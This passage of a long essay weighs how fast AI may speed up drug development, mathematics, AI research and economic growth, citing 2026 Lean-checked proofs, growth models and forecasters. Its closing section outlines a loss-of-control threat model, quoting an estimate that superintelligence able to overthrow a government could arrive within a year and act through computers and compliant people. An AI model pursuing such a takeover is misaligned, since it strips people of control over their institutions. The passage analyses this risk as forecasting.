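The argument for strict trials is that promising drugs often fail. Only about 15% of the drugs that pass phase 1 win approval. Companies drop some of the others for commercial reasons, but many are ineffective or harmful. If regulators had approved every drug after phase 1, patients would have received several failed drugs for each successful one. AI drugs do not yet have a phase 2 record that would justify treating them differently.

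Surrogate outcomes can mislead as badly as laboratory models can. In the 1980s doctors gave drugs such as flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because irregular heartbeats predicted sudden death and the drugs suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo in about 1,500 patients. Echt and colleagues (1991) reported that 63 patients died on the drugs and 26 on placebo. A model trained on the records of the time could easily have associated fewer irregular beats with longer life and recommended the drugs.

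The two sides disagree less about the time when nobody is on treatment. If Insilico had cut the gap before phase 3 from 25 months to six, and the time for recruitment and analysis within phase 3 from 25 months to 12, rentosertib's trial sequence would have taken 44 months instead of 76, with the same number of patients and the same year of treatment. AI could help by finding eligible patients and by preparing the next trial before the current one ends. But it will also send more drugs into trials, and many will compete for the same patients.

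## Research that needs no laboratory: mathematics, computing and AI itself

Mathematics and theoretical computer science are a useful comparison group for the laboratory sciences because their researchers do not have to recruit patients or wait for cells to grow. If physical tests are the main constraint on research, AI should have sped up these two fields much more than biology or chemistry. Contaldi's paper counts suggest that it did, but solved problems are better evidence than papers. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved several problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

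### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Users build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that experts have already checked. A small program called the kernel checks every proof. Because the kernel could contain a mistake, users can also export a proof and run it through independently written checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models found several bugs in the kernel and the other checkers that year. Breitner responded by creating con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false result.

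A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement is the right one. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless version in Lean would allow zero as well, and would be false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept this version as a statement but reject any attempted proof. A misstatement that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous, because it could have a valid proof.

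Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any proof that AI has written in Lean:

1. Does the statement in Lean match the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Computers can answer the last three. The first can take an expert a long time to answer, since just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, although OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Results without any Lean code are riskier. OpenAI warned that some of them "could have issues", according to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Three of those papers have since been retracted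 because of a sign error.

Putting a proof into Lean used to be slow work. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that in late 2020 the mathematician Johan Commelin thought one hard theorem by Peter Scholze could take a year or more. His team finished in July 2022, according to de Moura (2025). AI has removed most of that labour. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers. In September 2026 an Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem while Buzzard was still working on his own proof, as he reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026). At 13 million lines, the proof was so long that his computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. Anthropic therefore lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

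### Three results from the autumn of 2026

| Problem | Posed | AI result | Check in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing conjecture | 1991 | Proof found 18 October | 19 October |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 1999 | Refutation announced 26 October | Published with the result |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Proof released 20 November | Certified 21 November |

The local smoothing conjecture implies that waves can focus very strongly only for a short time. Guth, Wang and Zhang proved it in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension, as Yang (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. The proof also settled two other central problems, the Kakeya and Stein restriction conjectures. According to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), OpenAI put the written proof and the Lean version online.

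The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has a set of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and each extra switch doubles the number. The hypothesis was that every method needs time that grows exponentially with the number of switches. OpenAI's model found a method whose time grows more slowly than exponentially.

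The new method is no use in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to trying every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables (switches) or clauses (rules), and the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so better methods may follow.

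The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann linked to the spacing of the prime numbers, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. The hypothesis is that all the function's zeros, except the negative even numbers, are complex numbers with a real part of exactly 1/2. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two programs had confirmed that its theorem exactly matched Mathlib's expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis.

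Checking the proof took very little computing. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that con-leche checked all of it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another checker took 28 minutes on 80. By contrast, the dispute over A-Lab's compounds lasted more than two years.

AI has also sped up the checking of proofs written in ordinary language. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had told Vakil of problems in the proof, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

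### Records without an end

Yam News reported in late November 2026 that some of the best-known problems were still open, including P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and part of the Yang–Mills problem. The search for high-rank elliptic curves shows that progress can be limited even when tests require almost no resources.

An elliptic curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Mathematicians look for solutions in which x and y are both fractions. The curve's rank is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others. The record rank was 28 in 2006 and 29 in 2024. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that in August 2026, Alpöge and Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude, with a fairly simple prompt, to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within a few days.

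The pace then slowed. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, one of the searchers estimates that he and others have tried about 10 billion billion curves. They and other groups have found thousands with rank 30 or 31, but by mid-November only three with rank at least 32. All of the new curves come from a technique Noam Elkies introduced in 2006. Searching more curves raised the record by a few steps, much as screening more compounds only slightly improves the best one.

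The main question is whether ranks have an upper limit. A search can't answer this, because neither a new record nor a failure to find one would show whether ranks can rise forever. Blair Butler, one of the record holders, told Quanta Magazine that answering the question would need "some kind of genuine new idea". By November no human or AI had shown any sign of having one, but three months is a short time to wait. A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035, according to a post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

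### What limits mathematics now

Proofs have become much easier to produce than to understand. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that, according to Alpöge, a written version of his proof would run to about 60,000 pages. Reading it at ten pages a day would take about 16 years. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked this proof the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results.

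AI is helping with this too. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of the proof that runs to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide to the proof. Rubinstein (2026) notes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide still leaves 13 steps unproved. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years, but progress in the first week suggests that it could go faster.

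Work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis has followed a similar course. Xu (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, called the first version of OpenAI's disproof completely unreadable. He and others produced a clearer version before the announcement. They plan to write a fully readable proof and to hold two review meetings, one online by the end of 2026 and one in person in 2027.

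A readable account of a proof also needs its own check. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean check therefore provides no assurance about the written argument, which is what people would learn from.

How much this slows mathematics depends on what people want from a proof. Someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true can use it as soon as Lean accepts it, and an AI system can build on it without waiting for human readers, but anyone looking for ideas for the next problem has to understand the argument. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a widespread view that proofs were always a stand-in for understanding, and proposes giving academic credit for good explanations. Current incentives work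 against such explanations. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that people now use Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem owes the field an explanation, and criticises OpenAI for splitting its October results across so many files and for not properly crediting earlier ideas.

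Choosing questions may later limit progress. People had precisely stated all three problems in the table decades before AI solved them. Some of the burst of results in 2026 may therefore have come from clearing a backlog, and these results don't show how well AI can choose new questions worth answering. Choosing good definitions also takes judgement, and a poor choice is hard to undo once other work depends on it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but think a rushed one would probably do lasting damage. Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, proposed a project in which mathematicians use AI to deepen their own understanding of a problem instead of handing the problem over to it.

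Mathematics could also run short of people to do this work. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. These are expectations, and many respondents may stay. But nearly all of them answered before OpenAI released hundreds of results on 6 October, so their outlook may have worsened since.

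Human guidance still mattered for the hardest result. According to Torres, Alpöge worked repeatedly with Claude for months on the Riemann hypothesis, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. If that is typical, the number of experts who can guide an AI system may limit progress on the deepest problems, at least until models need less guidance.

### How much AI research AI does

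AI research falls between mathematics and laboratory science. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to train one model with it and another without it, then compare the two. The test needs no laboratory, but it uses expensive chips, and training a large model can take months.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) examined research tasks that the company's staff had given to AI agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the agents completed 46% of these tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

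How much agents speed up research depends on how much of a researcher's time their tasks would take, as well as on their success rate. Suppose that tasks of this length take up 30% of a researcher's time and that the researcher hands all of them to agents. If the agents complete 46%, they save about 14% of the researcher's time, and Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1.16. At March's success rate of 23%, the speedup would have been 1.07. Both figures ignore the time spent explaining tasks and checking the results. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, in which case the success rate would understate the improvement. An agent that monitors a training run saves someone from watching it, but the run finishes sooner only if the agent catches a fault.

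The same announcement put the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. This is a research cost, so research productivity rises only if results grow faster than costs.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models, which may share blind spots with the model they were rating. Even an accurate share would not show how much faster the work went. Suppose people used to do 100 units of work. If they now do 74 and Claude leads the other 26, the company completes no more research than before. If they still do 100 and Claude leads another 35, Claude's share is still about 26%, but the company does 35% more research. The extra work might also be worth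 less than the rest, for instance if it consists of experiments that nobody had thought worth running.

A direct measure would compare how quickly researchers reduced the computing needed to train a model to a given standard before and after they had AI agents, but neither figure provides that comparison.

### Whether chips are the bottleneck

Even if AI could do all of the thinking in AI research, the supply of chips might still limit the number of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), whose two estimates appeared earlier in the discussion of θ, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their method looks at how companies respond when computing gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that buys much more computing per researcher can probably use one in place of the other, while a company that keeps the ratio fixed probably needs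 both.

The companies bought much more computing per researcher, which is why the first estimate found no bottleneck. But their largest models grew too. Suppose a company gets ten times as much computing for research while its largest model comes to need ten times as much for training. It can run ten times as many experiments at the old size, but only as many at the new size as it could previously run at the old one. The second estimate counts only experiments near the new size, so the apparent substitution of computing for researchers disappears. That estimate came out slightly below zero, which is impossible in the paper's model, so it is probably imprecise. The data cover only four companies over ten years, which is too little to settle whether computing is a bottleneck.

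The disagreement is about whether experiments on small models reliably predict what will happen in large ones. If they do, clever researchers can learn a lot from a few chips; otherwise, they will have to wait for enough chips to test better ideas at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that large experiments are needed. An earlier estimate was that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations from those years on small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with model size. A company that could run only small experiments would therefore have underestimated the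 most important innovation of the period.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* makes the opposing case that much better researchers would also use chips better. They could design more informative experiments, stop failing ones early and find ways to test ideas on smaller models. The transformer doesn't rule this out, because researchers can see its advantage grow by comparing models of several modest sizes. That takes more computing than a single small test but far less than training the largest model.

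In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for anything that can definitely be tested, including AI research. The argument is plausible for tasks such as making a program run faster, which a computer can check in seconds. It is weaker for new ways of training large models, because even a clear test is expensive. A company can afford to check millions of attempted proofs, but it can't afford to train millions of large models.

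### What else differs from laboratory science

Mathematics sped up dramatically once AI became good at it, and nothing comparable has happened yet in fields that depend on physical tests. We would expect this gap if physical tests are a bottleneck, but part of it may exist because AI has become better at mathematics than at biology. Computers can check proofs quickly, so a company can let a model attempt a huge number of them and train it on the results. That part of the gap would narrow if models improved at biology.

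Mathematicians also write down most of what a reader needs to check a result, so tacit skill matters less than it does in laboratory work. In addition, AI companies put a lot of effort into famous problems and mostly publish their successes, so outsiders don't know how many attempts failed.

A theorem is complete once someone has proved it. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis counts as a major discovery in computer science, even though its algorithm cannot speed up any calculation that a real computer could perform. A drug candidate, by contrast, fails if it does not benefit patients.

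## What the bottlenecks imply for takeoff speed

AI has sped up mathematics far more than drug development, so no single number can describe how fast it will transform science and the economy. Takeoff speed depends on three processes: AI improving AI, AI improving other sciences, and new knowledge changing the physical economy.

### Three speeds

A bottleneck in one process need not slow the others. AI companies can train better models without experiments on animals or patients. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the evaluation group METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Drug trials and reviews still take about ten years. Even if AI stopped improving, companies could spend years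 putting existing AI and robots to work.

AI research runs on chips and electricity, so slow construction of chip factories and power stations could eventually hold it back. Better AI could in turn help engineers design those factories and the robots in them.

Plentiful ideas can be slow to turn into economic growth. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the American think tank EIG, describes a study by Fort and colleagues of more than four decades of data on US firms. Firms were getting at least as many ideas per dollar of research as before, and those ideas still helped them grow about as much. But growth had slowed at all firms for reasons unrelated to their ideas. EIG's possible explanations include ideas spreading more slowly from leading firms to the rest, the labour force growing more slowly, and large companies using political connections to limit competition.

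This seems to contradict the finding by Bloom and colleagues that research productivity has fallen for decades. They measure it as growth per researcher, so anything else that slows growth looks like a fall in research productivity, which may explain part of the difference. If Fort and colleagues are right, AI could give companies many more useful ideas without removing the other things that slow growth.

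Economic growth also doesn't measure some of the benefits of faster science. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that better health from AI-based research could matter more to people than any extra growth.

### A model of goods and ideas

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine these processes in one model of the US economy. Benjamin Jones's model, described earlier, covers only research. In this one, the production of both goods and ideas depends on many complementary tasks, and automation feeds on itself:

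1. The economy spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas.
2. Ideas make machines much better at their tasks and people slightly better at theirs.
3. When a machine becomes cheaper than a worker at some task, firms automate that task.
4. Output rises, which pays for more research.

Weak links, the economists' term for tasks that act as bottlenecks, slow this loop. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.3. That corresponds to a θ of about −2.3, a stronger bottleneck than the −1 that Benjamin Jones uses for research. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

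(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all the work a person could do remotely on a computer makes up about a third of the economy. Automating that work perfectly would raise output by about 19%.

The 19% is too low as a forecast because it leaves out anything that office workers who lose their jobs would go on to produce. If they doubled the workforce in the remaining human jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the same model would give about 48%, which is still small for a technology that does all office work for free.

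Jones and Tonetti also use the model to explain past growth, which they attribute mostly to moving tasks from people to machines. They estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their later productivity growth, even with their existing machines improving at the same pace.

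The March 2026 version of the paper then runs the model forward in two scenarios.

| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the present trend in 2060 | Infinite shortly before 2060 |

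No real economy can have infinite income, so the date only marks where the model breaks down. Even in the model, income becomes infinite only if machines take over every essential task. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

In the slow scenario, growth looks the same for 75 years whether or not machines will eventually be able to do everything. Growth figures from the next few decades would therefore be little help in predicting an explosion.

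### What the slow forecast depends on

These numbers are preliminary and have already changed. Slides for a May 2026 talk by Charles Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, put growth in the computer-like scenario at 13% by 2040 instead of nearly 10%, while the slow scenario barely changed.

The least certain input is the history of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years, a method they call their "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum figure for the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

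The long-run result is also sensitive to how strongly the loop feeds itself, which the model summarises in a number, Φ. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, long-run growth is

Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

as long as Φ is below 1. The slow scenario has a Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1% a year, which gives long-run growth of 19% a year. With a Φ of 0.9 it would be 9%, and above 1 growth would explode. The slow scenario is therefore close to the edge of an explosion, and growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 because the economy approaches its long-run rate so gradually.

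In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) argues that the model leaves out what is distinctive about AI. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task in fixed proportions, whereas Coey expects companies to aim research at whichever tasks are holding them back. The objection is reasonable, but companies had the same incentive throughout the 70 years of data, so the historical rate of automation already includes some of its effect.

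Coey's point about AI improving AI is harder to answer. Because the model has only one stock of ideas, it cannot represent an AI system that speeds up AI research while the rest of science stays the same. It merges the first two of the three speeds, which evidence from 2026 suggests have separated. Coey also doubts that the difficulty of finding new ideas will stay constant when AI can search and combine earlier work. And if AI systems count as digital workers, their number can grow as fast as companies buy chips, while the human workforce grows slowly.

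The March version came out 18 days after Coey's post and kept the single stock of ideas. Its computer-like scenario partly addresses the criticism by letting machines everywhere improve much faster, but it doesn't include a separate loop for AI research. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building a model with them.

The blog Bayesian Investor accepts the model's structure but disputes its inputs. In July 2026 it predicted general-purpose robots as capable as a typical person by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. If robots could do all the physical work that growth requires, human labour would no longer be a weak link, and σ would matter much less. The blog also points out that the paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI could have had much effect on them.

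Its case for robots by 2030 relies heavily on how quickly AI has improved at computer tasks. That is weak evidence about physical work, because a robot has to practise on real objects or in simulations that may be wrong. Charles Jones's slides cite self-driving cars as a warning, since they are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles. Today's robots can learn more general skills than those cars could, so they may not take as long, but 2030 leaves little time to develop the robots and build them in large numbers.

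### Ways past the physical limits

Very capable AI could respond to slow experiments by running more of them at once, choosing them better, and building the machines that carry them out.

Running experiments in parallel can sometimes replace running them in sequence, but the number of experiments needed rises steeply. Suppose a new battery material has three settings, such as temperature, pressure and composition, with ten options for each. A laboratory could find the best option for one setting, then the next, then the last. If the settings don't affect each other, this takes 30 experiments in three rounds. To finish in one round without relying on that assumption, the laboratory would have to test all 1,000 combinations. With five settings, it would need 50 experiments in five rounds or 100,000 in one.

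Better predictions reduce the number of experiments needed in the single round. If an AI model could correctly rule out seven of the ten options for each setting, only 27 combinations would remain, fewer than the original 30 experiments. A field with good predictions and plenty of robots could therefore cut many rounds to one, but it would still have to wait for that round, which can take years for a disease that progresses slowly.

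The shortage of robots and laboratories might be temporary. Some AI researchers describe an "industrial explosion", in which AI designs robots and factories that build more robots and factories with little human labour. Physical output would grow the way a population does, since each generation of machines makes the next. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that many economic models in which machines can do every task predict growth of 20% a year or more.

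A simple formula shows what this would take:

growth of machinery = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machinery − wear

Jones and Tonetti start their simulation with capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) worth two and a half years of output, or 40 cents of annual output per dollar of capital. The economy reinvests 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year, so the capital stock grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If robots replaced all workers but these numbers stayed the same, growth would be no faster than 3%. Reinvesting half of output would raise it to 15%.

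For the stock of machinery to double every year with half of output reinvested, each dollar of machinery would have to produce about $2.10 a year, five times as much as now. Running factories around the clock could provide some of that increase. A factory that now runs 40 hours a week could run more than four times as long, though many already run day and night. The rest would have to come from cheaper or faster machines. If AI could design those, ten years of doubling would multiply the stock about a thousandfold.

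Raw materials and energy would probably slow this process before ten doublings. Conversable Economist points out that AI cannot create more land or natural resources, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the main limits after 2030. New mines and power stations take years to permit and build. Robots could speed up the construction, but not the permits unless governments changed their rules.

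An industrial explosion would not have to wait for medical research, because industrial robot arms don't need clinical trials. Engineers can test how well an arm grips an object in minutes, although testing how quickly it wears out takes longer. Manufacturing could therefore change much faster than the treatment of diseases that progress slowly. Medicine would also benefit, but unevenly, because a thousand times as many robots could staff a thousand times as many laboratories but could not supply more patients with a rare disease or make a tumour grow faster.

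### Where forecasters see the bottleneck

Forecasters disagree partly because they focus on different bottlenecks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast society changes. They place predictions like Amodei's "compressed" century among views that ignore such limits.

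They also criticise people who treat the limits as fixed. They think the objection that AI cannot speed up medicine because trials take years should lead people to ask how to make trials faster. The record of rentosertib fits this view, since its developer waited 25 months between two trials while no patient was on treatment.

Patel is mainly concerned with AI improving AI. Until the autumn of 2026, Patel expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In November, Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Patel argues that AI research suits present systems even better than mathematics does, because companies mostly want methods that measurably improve their models and don't need a deep theory of why the methods work.

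In a later episode, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. The forecast depends on AI becoming very good at one narrow job, AI research, and on the resulting improvements spreading to other skills. The transformer offers some precedent, since researchers invented it for translation and it turned out to work for many other tasks.

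In contrast, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. The rejections may matter less for Patel's forecast, since a company can use a better training method without a good paper about it. But choosing which methods to try is also open-ended, and the doubling that METR found applies only to well-scoped tasks. Patel expects AI to compress the roughly six years of progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year. A doubling, though large, falls well short of that.

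Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that smarter AI could keep improving itself for long with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), an episode of Patel's podcast, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

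Erdil has also argued that a transformation needs more than intelligence. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 episode, he and Tamay Besiroglu compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, which required changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more powerful engines.

| | Main bottleneck | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | People and organisations | Fast progress in AI, slower change in society |
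| Patel | AI research, until AI can do it | AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Erdil | Chips and real-world data | Full automation by 2040 (median) |
| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks that still need people | Growth of 2.5% by 2075, or nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Bayesian Investor | Robots until about 2030, then limits such as energy | Growth of at least 30% by 2040 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. AI might match every expert by 2030, as Patel expects, while hospitals and construction firms take decades to reorganise, which is consistent with Kapoor and colleagues' view. Patel and Erdil disagree more directly, and evidence on how much AI companies can improve their models without many more chips would decide between them. Erdil's median is hard to reconcile with Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, because growth in Jones and Tonetti's model explodes once machines can do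 every task. Erdil's forecast for AI, though more cautious, therefore still implies radical economic change.

### Slow benefits and fast risks

The dangers of AI could arrive quickly even if economic growth rises slowly. In an essay, Charles Jones (2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward the harm. People get the largest gains only after AI has improved nearly every link in a chain, while someone who wants to cause damage may need to break only one.

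The model's formula shows how uneven these effects can be. In an economy with 20 equally important tasks and a σ of 0.3, output would slightly more than double if AI made 17 of the tasks infinitely productive. If an attack cut one task to a tenth of its normal level and nobody could be moved to help, output would fall by about 65%. In practice, people would work around some of the damage, as they did when supply chains failed during the Covid-19 pandemic, but repairs take time.

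Charles Jones gives two examples of attacks in which someone uses an AI system that is superhuman at programming, one on the financial system and one on a virology laboratory. Neither attack requires new medicines, robots or a faster economy. An attacker could act as soon as the AI was capable enough, while a hospital that wanted to use the same AI might spend years on approval and training.

But a single hard step can hold up an attack too. Making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill, and in the randomised trial described earlier, AI did not help novices complete the core tasks. Trained biologists with newer models might benefit more. Cyberattacks have fewer physical steps, so the argument for fast harm is stronger for them. Defenders can also use AI, but they have to find and repair many flaws, and an attacker may need only one.

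The risk of losing control of AI also depends mainly on how fast AI improves AI. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of the views of Christiano, an AI safety researcher. According to that summary, Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This is one researcher's judgement, and informed people disagree widely. Erdil, for example, gives a lower estimate for an intelligence explosion. But slow clinical trials and factory construction would do little to reduce this risk, because an AI system could do much of the damage through computers and people who follow its instructions.

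In his slides, Charles Jones roughly calculates how much prevention is worth. American policymakers often value avoiding one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of the country's output each year. Jones notes that the calculation ignores how well the spending would work, which is a serious gap. He describes a much smaller budget of $100 billion, about a third of 1% of US output, as easy to justify.
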